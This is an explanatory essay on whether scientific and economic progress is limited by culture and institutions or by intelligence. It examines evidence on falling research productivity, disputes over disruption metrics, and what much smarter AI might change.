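# Is Progress Limited by Culture or by Intelligence? What Smarter AI Would Change

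## The claim that culture, not intelligence, holds back progress

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are trying to build systems that do intellectual work better than people do. Many people in the industry expect these systems to greatly speed up science, technology and economic growth. Other writers doubt this. They argue that progress is slow mostly because of how people organize themselves and what they are willing to believe, and that ministries, journals and interest groups would hold back smart machines as they hold back smart people now.

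The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes this claim plainly in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that engineers will build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people seriously predict that rich economies would then grow by 10, 15 or 20 percent a year, compared with the 2 or 3 percent considered good today. Fukuyama is skeptical because he doesn't think a lack of cognitive ability is the "binding constraint" on growth, meaning the factor that sets its pace. Humanity already has more total brainpower than ever before.

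Fukuyama's best example is drinking water. He heard an engineer from a leading AI firm suggest that AI would soon provide clean water to struggling cities in the developing world. He answers that everyone already knows what a good municipal water system looks like. But residents do not want to pay more for water, unionized water workers fear for their jobs, business owners do not want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, but "it will have no way of overcoming them."

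Writers on stagnation sometimes give a similar diagnosis. Stagnation here means the slowdown in rich countries since about 1970 in productivity growth and, on some measures, in scientific breakthroughs. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) criticizes the investor Peter Thiel's view that Western technology has stagnated for half a century. It attributes the trouble more to badly aligned incentives and institutions than to a shortage of ideas. Institutions are lasting sets of rules and roles, such as peer review or a drug regulator.

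### The argument step by step

Two terms need fixing first. Intelligence here means the ability to find good solutions to new problems, whether a person, a group or a machine has it. Conformity means following what others in one's group believe or do because they believe or do it. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Today, institutions, incentives and conformity set the pace of progress, and a shortage of intelligence does not.
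2. If one factor sets the pace of a process, adding more of some other factor speeds the process up only a little.
3. Institutions, incentives and conformity would still set the pace if AI were far more intelligent than people.
4. Therefore, AI far more intelligent than people would speed progress up only a little.

Premise 1 is about the present, and historians and economists can investigate it. Premise 3 is a prediction that needs its own support, because institutions could limit progress today without limiting it once AI is far smarter. Fukuyama argues for premise 1 in detail, at least for city water, but supports premise 3 with little more than the remark that the machine would have no way of overcoming the obstacles. He may be right, but nobody has yet seen a city's water politics handled by a negotiator much better than any human, one who could work out what each union, shopkeeper and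 minister would accept in exchange for the new pipes.

Fukuyama returned to the point in an essay of March 2026, which You On AI Field Guide's *The Three Circles of Policy* quotes. He divides policy into identifying a problem, finding the best solution and putting it into practice, and he thinks intelligence is "of limited help" with the last step. Part of his reason is that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, cannot itself deal with the people affected. Whether it can depends on what software its owners connect it to, so this is weak support for a claim about all future AI. The water case offers a better reason, because the people blocking a solution there know what they want, and a cleverer plan gives them no motive to stop wanting it.

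One can accept premise 1 without accepting premise 3. The pseudonymous blogger algon33, in *Brainworms > IQ*, once believed that raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would fix society, but dropped the idea after seeing how firmly brilliant people hold their own group's mistaken beliefs. Fifteen points would lift a median person to about the top sixth of today's population, which algon33 does not think is enough to escape a bad culture. But algon33 leaves open whether a mind could escape one if it were as far above Alexander Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, as Grothendieck was above an ordinary person. There is no evidence either way, which is a general problem with premise 3.

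### Four limits that people run together

Fukuyama's water example is about culture and politics, but his essay also describes limits that are not political. He argues that a machine can plan a better mousetrap but someone has to make it, that designers learn by building things that fail, and that at 10 percent growth a year China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water and energy. This debate involves at least four different limits, and more intelligence would affect each differently.

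Conformity of belief keeps people from having good ideas and from accepting those of others. algon33 reads the history of science as full of able people who would not give up a favorite theory without overwhelming evidence, and sometimes not even then. It is hard to guess whether AI would strengthen or weaken this conformity. A system that learns from human writing may adopt the beliefs in it, but has no career to lose by dropping them.

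Rules and vested interests hold back ideas that many people already accept. The water system is one example, and a project that waits two years for a permit is another.

The time and materials needed for physical work would slow progress even in a society without politics. *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on the blog The Technium by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, is the classic statement of this objection. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking about a problem smartly enough is all it takes to solve it. He was criticizing a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some custom proteins by email and has the beginnings of nanotechnology two days later. Kelly replied that this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the data that would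 settle the matter do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, which take time because cells metabolize at their own speed.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) repeated the argument and added that simulations don't remove the need for slow experiments. A simulation runs faster than the thing it models only because it leaves something out. To learn whether the omission matters, researchers have to check the simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. Kelly also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a collider.

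That last claim is too strong. Old data often contain answers that no one has managed to extract, and this was partly true of protein folding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins by computation, and Fukuyama himself lists it among AI's achievements. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, much as Kelly would have expected. Kelly's forecasts about AI have held up less well. In 2017 he saw no sign that AI's abilities were growing exponentially and thought that no AI would be general-purpose. In June 2026 Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had struggled to produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at the leading AI firms, with similar gains in biology, mathematics, law and translation. The objection about experiments still stands, because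 it never depended on AI staying weak.

The last limit is the difficulty of the problems. Some questions need more or better thought than anyone has given them, so a shortage of intelligence limits progress on them almost by definition. In the stagnation debate, this means that if discovery has slowed because earlier generations solved the easier problems, the slowdown is not evidence that culture is to blame.

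Only conformity and rules, along with the interests behind those rules, are cultural limits, but writers who doubt that AI will change much often list them with other kinds of limits. *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?*, a blog essay on why daily life might stay familiar even after AI surpasses people, mentions concrete cure times alongside permit applications. Both delay construction. Legislation can't make concrete harden sooner, but chemists have developed fast-setting cements, so a physical limit isn't necessarily fixed. A legislature could abolish the permit requirement in an afternoon, but persuading it to do so may be hard, even though people made the rule.

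### Two replies

Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how knowledge and habits pass between people and change over generations, object to setting culture against intelligence. Henrich (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and networks over generations rather than from innate brainpower. Larger, more diverse and better-connected networks of minds innovate faster. If so, culture is the main source of invention as well as an obstacle to it, and the question about AI is whether it enlarges the network or makes everyone in it think alike. *Limits to Learning* criticizes AI researchers for largely failing to absorb this account.

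The other reply, from people who expect superintelligence soon, directly disputes premise 3. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sums up their position in three claims: AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss a century of progress packed into a decade. On this view, enough intelligence would solve the social problem by finding a deal that everyone accepts, outpace it by doing the rest of the work so fast that the delay hardly matters, or go around it by using a method or a place where the obstacle doesn't apply. Each of the three claims, as Williams points out, combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and the cultural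 objection is mainly about the speed.

People on this side can accept that institutions are slow. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares politics to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. But he draws a different conclusion from Fukuyama's. He expects AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years that the US Congress may take to pass a law. A slow institution holds back only the work that has to go through it. Training a new AI model has required far less permission than laying water pipes, which requires the city's consent at every street corner.

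### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A good part of the disagreement is over what "intelligence" means. In everyday use it means individual mental ability, roughly what IQ tests are designed to measure. Many writers on AI use it to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and in that sense a whole society can have more or less of it. Individual mental ability contributes to this broader ability but is far from all of it. Flying to the moon, for example, also takes metals, machine tools, suppliers, and thousands of people who do what they agreed to do.

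The claim that intelligence does not hold back progress looks strong if intelligence means individual brainpower. Human brains have not grown over the last 20,000 years, yet nearly all technological progress happened in that time. Something else must have changed: tools, institutions, the number of people and the connections between them. But if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the claim nearly contradicts itself. A city that knows how to supply clean water but can't get the pipes laid is bad at achieving its goals, and to that extent it lacks intelligence. Fukuyama clearly means brainpower, since he is adding up what is in people's heads. People who expect superintelligence can make the opposite mistake. They may define it as the ability to achieve almost anything, so that no social limit could stop it, and then infer from high scores on reasoning tests that it is close.

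Separating the two meanings leaves a factual question about how much a society's ability to achieve its goals rises when it gets more brainpower, human or artificial. The answer depends on the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task gets done when someone adds intelligence and changes nothing else. Long-run history is less help here than it seems, because human brains hardly changed. The record shows what happens when culture varies and individual brainpower stays the same, but it contains almost no cases of the reverse.

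### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Premise 2 has an exact version. A bottleneck is the step in a process that sets its overall pace, so that speeding up the other steps helps little. Computer engineers work out how little with Amdahl's law, which they first used to estimate the gain from adding processors to a computer. Let *p* be the share of a job's total time that AI can speed up, and let *k* be how many times faster that share becomes. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

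1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks. Researchers spend 80 of them reading, designing and analyzing, and the other 20 waiting for experiments and approvals, so *p* is 0.8. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the 80 weeks shrink to 0.8 of a week, but the waiting still takes 20. The project now takes 20.8 weeks, so it is about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 5 times faster.

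A fivefold gain is still more than "only a little." Across all of science, it would fit a century's work into about twenty years. The skeptics' conclusion holds only if *p* is small. Kelly suggests that thinking may be a small part of science, and if it is a fifth (*p* = 0.2), the same hundredfold improvement makes the project only 1.25 times faster. So the answer depends heavily on *p*, which is different for every kind of work and which few people on either side try to estimate.

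The value of *p* can also change. The formula treats the slow steps as fixed, but AI might choose experiments so well that the project needs half as many, or handle the paperwork that held up an approval. If half of the 20 weeks of waiting becomes work that AI can speed up, *p* rises to 0.9 and the project runs about 9.2 times faster. That is a bigger improvement than infinitely fast thinking could bring if the waiting stayed the same. People who expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their successors, tend to think that outsiders overestimate the slow share because they underestimate what very good thinking can do. The slow share can also grow. If every researcher writes ten times as many papers and the number of referees stays the same, reviews will take longer.

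Neither the formula nor a general theory of culture or intelligence is enough to predict which of these will happen. That requires looking at specific cases and asking what limited progress in each one and what happened when someone added intelligence.

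## Falling research productivity since 1970

The most debated case is the last half century in rich countries, which have hired many more researchers without getting faster growth. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) gives the American figures. Output per person grew about 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, about 2 percent from 1974 to 1999, and about 1.4 percent since 2000. Yet the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s.

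The increase in the number of researchers is the closest thing in recent history to an experiment in adding brainpower to a society, although the added researchers had ordinary human intelligence. Economic growth did not speed up as a result. This could support Fukuyama's view, but it could also mean that research problems were getting harder, in which case the lesson for AI is nearly the opposite.

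### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

In many economic models, including the one that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize, a country's growth rate is proportional to its number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this with a simple division:

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

If the models are right, research productivity should stay constant. The economists' best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 35 percent a year (ln 2 / 2, with continuous compounding), and they treat the rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To count researchers, they divided the total research spending of about 40 chip firms and equipment makers by the average pay of highly educated workers. The result is the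 number of people the money could have hired, which they call "effective" researchers, and it rose by a factor of 18 over the same period.

If the number of researchers in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity fell from 35 in 1971 to 35 / 18, or about 1.9, in 2014, a decline of about 6.8 percent a year. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling about every six weeks.

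The factor of 18 depends on whose spending is counted. It drops to 8 if each firm's research is weighted by its share of semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 on a broad count. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but this means little because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues repeated the analysis for crops, medicine and the whole US economy. The table gives average changes per year. For heart disease, they measured effort by the number of publications on clinical trials, and output by years of life saved.

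| Case | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, since the 1930s | +4.3% | −5.1% |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | +6.8% | −6.8% |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (seed research only) | +7.8% | −9.9% |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 (seeds and crop protection) | +1.3% | +1.3% |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | +6.0% | −3.5% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | +7.1% | −7.2% |

Cotton is the exception, and only on the broader count of research. For the whole economy, the annual declines compound to a fall in research productivity by a factor of 41. Increased research effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower productivity growth for the remaining factor of less than 2. So research productivity fell mostly because growth didn't speed up as research expanded, and only slightly because growth slowed.

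Chip firms often treated the two-year doubling as a target and planned their research around it. An industry that spends whatever it takes to hit a fixed target will improve at a constant rate by design, so the calculation shows how much more expensive the target became but can't show how fast chips would have improved if firms had set their spending by what they found worthwhile instead of by the target.

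Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. The choice of benchmark greatly affects measured productivity. After 43 years of doubling every two years, engineers add about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year as they did at the start, or about 160,000 times as many per effective researcher. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the right unit for a debate about growth rates, but a fall in productivity measured this way does not mean that researchers have become worse at their jobs.

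### Do new papers still change direction?

Economic growth is a distant and noisy effect of science, so other researchers have looked for a slowdown in the papers themselves. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. An earlier version, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), uses the same measure, the CD index, which runs from −1 for work that consolidates earlier research to 1 for work that disrupts it. To score a paper, one counts three groups of papers from the next five years: those that cite the paper but none of its references (*F*), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (*B*), and those that cite at least one of the references but not the paper (*R*). Then

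CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Suppose a paper on a new microscope cites two older papers on lenses. Over the next five years, six papers cite only the microscope paper, two cite it along with a lens paper, and two cite only a lens paper. The score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. It is positive because most people who use the new work no longer need the old. If instead two papers cite only the microscope paper and six cite it along with a lens paper, the score is −0.4.

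*Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) summarizes the *Nature* result as a fall of around 90 percent in average disruption scores between 1945 and 2010. The fall was steepest in the early part of the period, which includes the best decades of American growth, so it is harder to link to stagnation.

The dispute over this result is mostly about missing data. If the database is missing the microscope paper's reference list, *B* and *R* are zero, and all eight papers that cite the microscope paper count toward *F*. Its score is then 8 / 8 = 1, the maximum, whether the true score was 0.4 or −0.4. If old records lack references more often than new ones, old science will look more disruptive than it was.

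*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argued that this had happened. Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a perfect score in the original data. A bug in plotting software had hidden these papers from the study's histograms, but they still counted in its averages. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents that had perfect scores and supposedly no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. When they removed all perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

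Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' own data were worse. For papers, the critics had relied largely on SciSciNet, a free database, because the original database, Web of Science, is closed. Park and colleagues matched the critics' sample to other databases and found that a fifth of it was not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. In the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, the score still falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is about twice the average paper's score of 0.040; the average Nobel-winning paper scores 0.131.

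*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. The reply makes a good case that some decline is real. In one test, the critics removed every perfect score, which also excluded papers that deserved one. But the original headline figure of a 90 percent fall was probably much too high, and the disagreement is now largely about the size of the decline. In their preprint, the critics called data errors the "hidden drivers" of the decline, while the title of their *Nature* article says only that errors "can partially drive" it. A statement from the critics' university, VUB, still says that almost the entire decline disappears, though it adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

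*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) describes another problem, which better records would not fix. The index tends to fall simply because the number of papers and patents grows. If the microscope paper had cited 40 papers instead of two, later authors would have been more likely to cite at least one of them, and the microscope paper's score would have dropped even if the microscope were just as good. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, a reanalysis by Petersen's group suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

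*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk coauthored, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The list comes from one side of the dispute, but some of the studies do not use citations. One analyzed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others found declines in car models, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. Wu and colleagues take this breadth as confirmation. It could also be a reason for caution, because modern peer review can hardly explain a decline in woodblock prints. Perhaps every genre becomes less disruptive with age, or perhaps any measure that compares works with their predecessors favors early works, which have few predecessors.

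### Harder ideas or worse institutions

*Against the burden of knowledge* compares research to a car that burns more and more fuel without speeding up. The car may be climbing a hill, driving on a rough road, or wasting fuel in its engine, and the driver can't tell which from the fuel gauge. Likewise, falling research productivity could result from harder problems, barriers to using new ideas, or wasteful scientific institutions.

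The simplest explanation is that earlier generations made the easy discoveries, such as the electron, which can't be made again. A related explanation is the burden of knowledge, which the economist Benjamin Jones documented. As knowledge accumulates, each researcher has to learn more before adding to it. Inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams. But longer training can't fully explain the decline, because research effort has grown a great deal even after Ritter discounts for that training. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* adds that search engines, online archives and video calls should have reduced this burden.

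People who blame institutions and culture for the decline commonly offer three hypotheses, which can all be true: a few cautious agencies have come to control most research funding, regulation and bureaucracy have grown, and the public has become more skeptical of progress or openly hostile to it. Cautious funding affects which ideas researchers look for, while regulation affects which ideas anyone can use. Public hostility can affect both, by discouraging talented people from research and by leading people to vote for more rules. City Journal's *How to accelerate science* also blames a system that rewards orthodoxy, a claim that needs evidence from within particular fields.

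The view that institutions are to blame for the decline is now influential in Washington. Ritter reads a July 2026 White House report on science as blaming federal funding agencies and universities, and Curry and Waltman point out that the report cites the disputed disruption study. Even if every number in that study were right, it would not support this view, because a falling score is not evidence of what caused the fall.

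In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek argue that the problem arises after firms come up with ideas. They rely on a study by Teresa Fort and four colleagues, including Goldschlag, of research spending, patents and growth at American firms over more than four decades. Fort's team found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that the link between a firm's ideas and its growth is roughly as strong as it was. The team did find a downward trend in growth common to all firms, whatever their ideas.

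This contradicts the title of the Bloom paper more than its data. Firms could get a steady number of patents per dollar while each patent mattered less, though the stable link between ideas and growth is evidence against this. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest several causes for the common trend. Ideas may spread more slowly from the best firms to the rest, slower workforce growth may mean fewer startups, and large firms may use political connections to keep competitors out. They do not attribute the whole trend to regulation, and in earlier work Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal rules alone could not explain the decline in business dynamism.

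### Comparing fields and countries

If institutions were the main cause of the decline, fields with different institutions should show different trends. Drug companies need a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine, while chip companies can sell a faster processor as soon as they can make it. Yet research productivity fell about twice as fast for chips. The comparison is rough. Bloom and colleagues measured drug output by the number of new drugs, which makes the decline look smaller than a growth rate would. Chip firms also expanded their research faster, and when output grows at a steady rate, measured productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises. Still, the decline in chips was steep without a drug-style regulator, so such a regulator isn't necessary for a steep fall.

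Funk told Marketplace's *Disruptive advancements in science are slowing, new report shows* (2023) that the decline was "more or less everywhere". This surprised his team because a leading explanation was that easy discoveries were running out, which one would expect to happen sooner in some fields than in others. A cause that all fields share, such as a common system of careers and grants, would explain the uniformity better, but so would a data flaw that affects them all.

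Fields where disruption has risen may be more informative than those where it has fallen. STITCHES's *Surgery research is becoming less disruptive* (2026) found that the average disruption score of 2.4 million papers fell from 0.0049 in the 1970s to −0.0017 in the 2010s. Yet Wu and colleagues list a study that found rising disruption in fetal surgery. Fetal surgeons work in much the same system of hospitals, journals and funders as other surgeons, but their field is young. This favors the view that easy discoveries run out, though not conclusively, because a young field also has fewer established authorities to defer to. In AI, disruption rose in papers after 2014, but a study of patents found a decline over the past two decades.

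Comparing countries is hard because an easy discovery made in one country is no longer left for researchers elsewhere to make, and scientists in Tokyo and Chicago want to publish in the same journals. One study that Wu and colleagues list found that scores rose from 2010 to 2019 for journals from China, India and South Korea. But the scores started low, so the rise could reflect catching up rather than better institutions.

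The most direct test is to change an institution while the problems stay the same. One study in the inventory, by Boot and Vladimirov, comes close by using a US patent reform of 2000 to look for cause and effect. It reports that the share of nondisruptive patents rose substantially. So rules can change what people patent, but a reform in 2000 can't explain a slowdown that began around 1970.

### Why the cause matters for AI

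How much AI would speed up research depends on why research productivity fell. The project in the earlier example took 100 weeks, with 80 spent thinking and 20 spent waiting for experiments and approvals. Suppose a similar project now takes 200 weeks, so research productivity has halved, and AI then makes the thinking 100 times faster.

If the problems got harder and all the extra time went into thinking, the project has 180 weeks of thinking and 20 of waiting. With AI it takes 1.8 + 20 = 21.8 weeks, which is about 9.2 times faster and a week longer than the easier project would take with AI. If approvals got slower instead, the project has 80 weeks of thinking and 120 of waiting. With AI it takes 0.8 + 120 = 120.8 weeks, which is about 1.7 times faster. An economist who saw only the 200-week totals could not tell the two projects apart, but AI would speed up the first more than five times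 as much as the second.

AI might also help less with harder problems. If it speeds up the thinking on them only tenfold, the first project takes 38 weeks, which is still about 5.3 times faster than before. The bigger uncertainty is whether harder problems need more thought or more equipment and experiments. We can't tell from Bloom and colleagues' figures, because their measure of "effective researchers" includes money spent on laboratories and materials. If each advance in chips needs a more expensive factory, better ideas will help only as far as they make the factory cheaper or unnecessary.

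Cautious funding affects which projects people start more than how long they take, so it doesn't fit this arithmetic. A very capable AI could finish a dull project in a week without making it worth doing, but cheaper research would let more people pursue unfashionable ideas without agency funding. The slow spread of ideas between firms is closer to waiting. If Goldschlag and Ozimek are right, a large increase in ideas from AI would mostly help the firms that are already good at using them, unless AI also helped the others catch up.

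Harder problems seem the better explanation for chips and corn, since progress there continued for decades at steadily rising cost. The evidence is much less clear for the economy as a whole. The US government is trying to act on both explanations. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for "AI-native" scientific institutions and describes the Genesis Mission, a program that aims to double the productivity of American research through AI. A doubling would offset about 14 years of decline at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured for the US economy.

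## Scientific fields that crowd around established work

If conformity holds science back, there must already be good ideas that a field ignores because of who or what dominates it. The German physicist Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, thought this was normal. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up already knowing it, not because the opponents are persuaded.

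Taken literally, Planck's principle has not held up well. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, report that earlier researchers found little sign that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices do. But revolutions may be a poor test of the principle, because anyone who ignores a successful new theory has a lot to lose. In most research, scientists disagree about which questions and methods deserve attention, and no single result settles the matter, so a powerful person's preferences may count for more. The three economists therefore studied ordinary research in the life sciences.

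### What happens when a leading scientist dies

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" covers 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. An early death removes a dominant person from a field at a time that has little to do with the state of its ideas, so it is about as close to an experiment as this subject allows.

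For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, Azoulay and colleagues defined a subfield of articles with similar content. They found these articles with a tool from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. The tool compares words and subject keywords and does not use citations or collaborations. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields. One consists of 72 articles related to a 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003.

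The comparison group was 31,142 subfields built the same way around papers by stars who had not died. Each paper matched a dead star's paper in journal and year, and roughly matched it in number of authors, citations and the star's age. One match for the yeast paper was about the hepatitis C virus. The difference in topic matters little because the economists compared how each subfield changed over time, and the two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths.

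Their statistical model gives a coefficient β for the effect of a death on the number of articles per year. It converts to a percentage change of

100 × (*e*^β − 1)

Articles by the star's former coauthors fell by 20.7 percent (β = −0.232). The count excludes the star's own papers, so the fall isn't simply the loss of those papers. Articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Coauthors had written only about 11 percent of the articles to begin with, so the total rose by about 5 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

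Non-collaborators published about 38 percent more articles that ranked in the top 1 percent of all biomedical papers by citations, and about 26 percent more in the next 4 percent. The number of their little-cited articles showed no clear change. Most of the growth came from people who had written little or nothing in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues were surprised that the star's rivals didn't take over.

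This supports only half of Planck's remark. A death did open the subfield, but mostly to scientists from outside it, who were not necessarily young. They worked on its central questions with newer ideas from other areas. The number of articles that cited none of the subfield's own literature rose by about 14 percent, with no increase among those that did cite it.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away more because they saw little to gain from challenging a famous person than because stars blocked them. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The influx was about 13 percent where the star was among the more highly cited and close to zero elsewhere. Surviving allies may also have kept outsiders away, since no influx is visible where many of a prominent star's collaborators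 had recently served on grant panels. But this comparison rests on a small group of subfields, and Azoulay and colleagues present it as a correlation.

In absolute terms the effect is small. Non-collaborators publish about 3.3 articles a year in an average subfield, so an increase of 8.6 percent means one extra article every three and a half years. The average star was active in about seven subfields, so each death adds roughly two articles a year in total. A field usually has other leading figures too, so the effect of losing one reflects only part of the field's conformity.

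The study also can't show that science as a whole benefited. The newcomers did not publish more in total. They moved effort from other subfields, and nobody knows what they would have found there. Citations are also an imperfect guide, because researchers in a subfield that has lost its main author have to cite someone else. In an earlier working paper version of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin concluded that star scientists hold on to their position a bit too long. In the 2019 version, they dropped this conclusion and called the implications for social welfare "ambiguous." A dominant figure may help a young field settle on shared methods, and the hope of becoming one may encourage scientists to take risks.

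Still, people did not become more intelligent when a star scientist died. Outsiders brought in useful ideas that were already available in neighboring fields once they expected a friendlier reception. This is fairly direct evidence for the cultural diagnosis, at least in one branch of science. The implications for AI are less clear. Outsiders weigh the effort of learning a new field against the likely reward, so AI that makes the learning easier should bring in some people whom a star now deters. But it would not do much about reviewers who prefer the star's approach.

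### Crowded fields and their famous papers

A famous paper can dominate a field for much longer than its author does. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to find out what happens to new work when a field publishes more papers each year. They predicted that new work would replace famous papers more slowly, even though more papers should include more good ones.

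One reason is that people can read only so much. Reviewers and readers who can't keep up stop judging each new paper on its merits and place it by its relation to work they already know. Authors respond by tying their papers to famous ones and avoiding ideas that are hard to place. The other reason is that when too many new ideas appear at once, they keep each other from spreading. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when sand pours in quickly, many small slides run into each other and none gets far. Likewise, a new idea needs time to spread among readers before many others arrive.

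Electrical and electronic engineering shows the pattern. As the field grew, its most-cited papers took a larger share of all citations:

| Papers published per year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% | Share to the top 1% | Share to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans measured how similar a field's ranking of its 50 most-cited papers is from one year to the next, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The figure is 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers receive about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent receive about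 17 percent fewer. Papers that break into the top 0.1 percent take a median of nine years to do so in a field of 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field of 100,000. So a paper in a very large field probably won't become famous unless it does so soon after publication.

Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Chu and Evans also found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score drops from 49 percent to 13 percent between fields of the smallest and largest of these sizes. But that index tends to fall whenever the number of papers grows, so the drop is poor evidence that the ideas themselves are less disruptive. The top 50 will also be more stable in a large field even if nobody has become more conformist. In a small field, two or three citations may separate the 20th paper from the 40th, so chance will reshuffle them every year, while in a large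 field the gaps are wider. The shares in the table are harder to explain away on these grounds.

Age is another possible explanation. A new field may try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it, so that the established work draws people in. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tried to separate size from age. After they adjusted for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects, publishing ten times as many papers raised the year-to-year similarity of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. Without those adjustments, the rise was nearly 0.25. Size seems to matter, but considerably less than a simple comparison of large and small fields suggests, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes.

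The supplement also provides evidence on Planck's principle. In electrical engineering, scientists who trained when the field was small did not keep citing as widely after it grew. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1 percent. The field's current size mattered 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the author entered it. Since veterans adapt to the field's current size like everyone else, waiting for them to retire would not help much.

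A citation also takes little effort. An engineer may cite a famous paper out of courtesy, or to show a reviewer what kind of work this is, and then do something quite new. Some ideas do spread quickly in very large fields. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls its conclusion "very plausible" but makes an exception for new tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Researchers who see such a tool work don't need others to endorse it, so new tools have an easier time than new theories.

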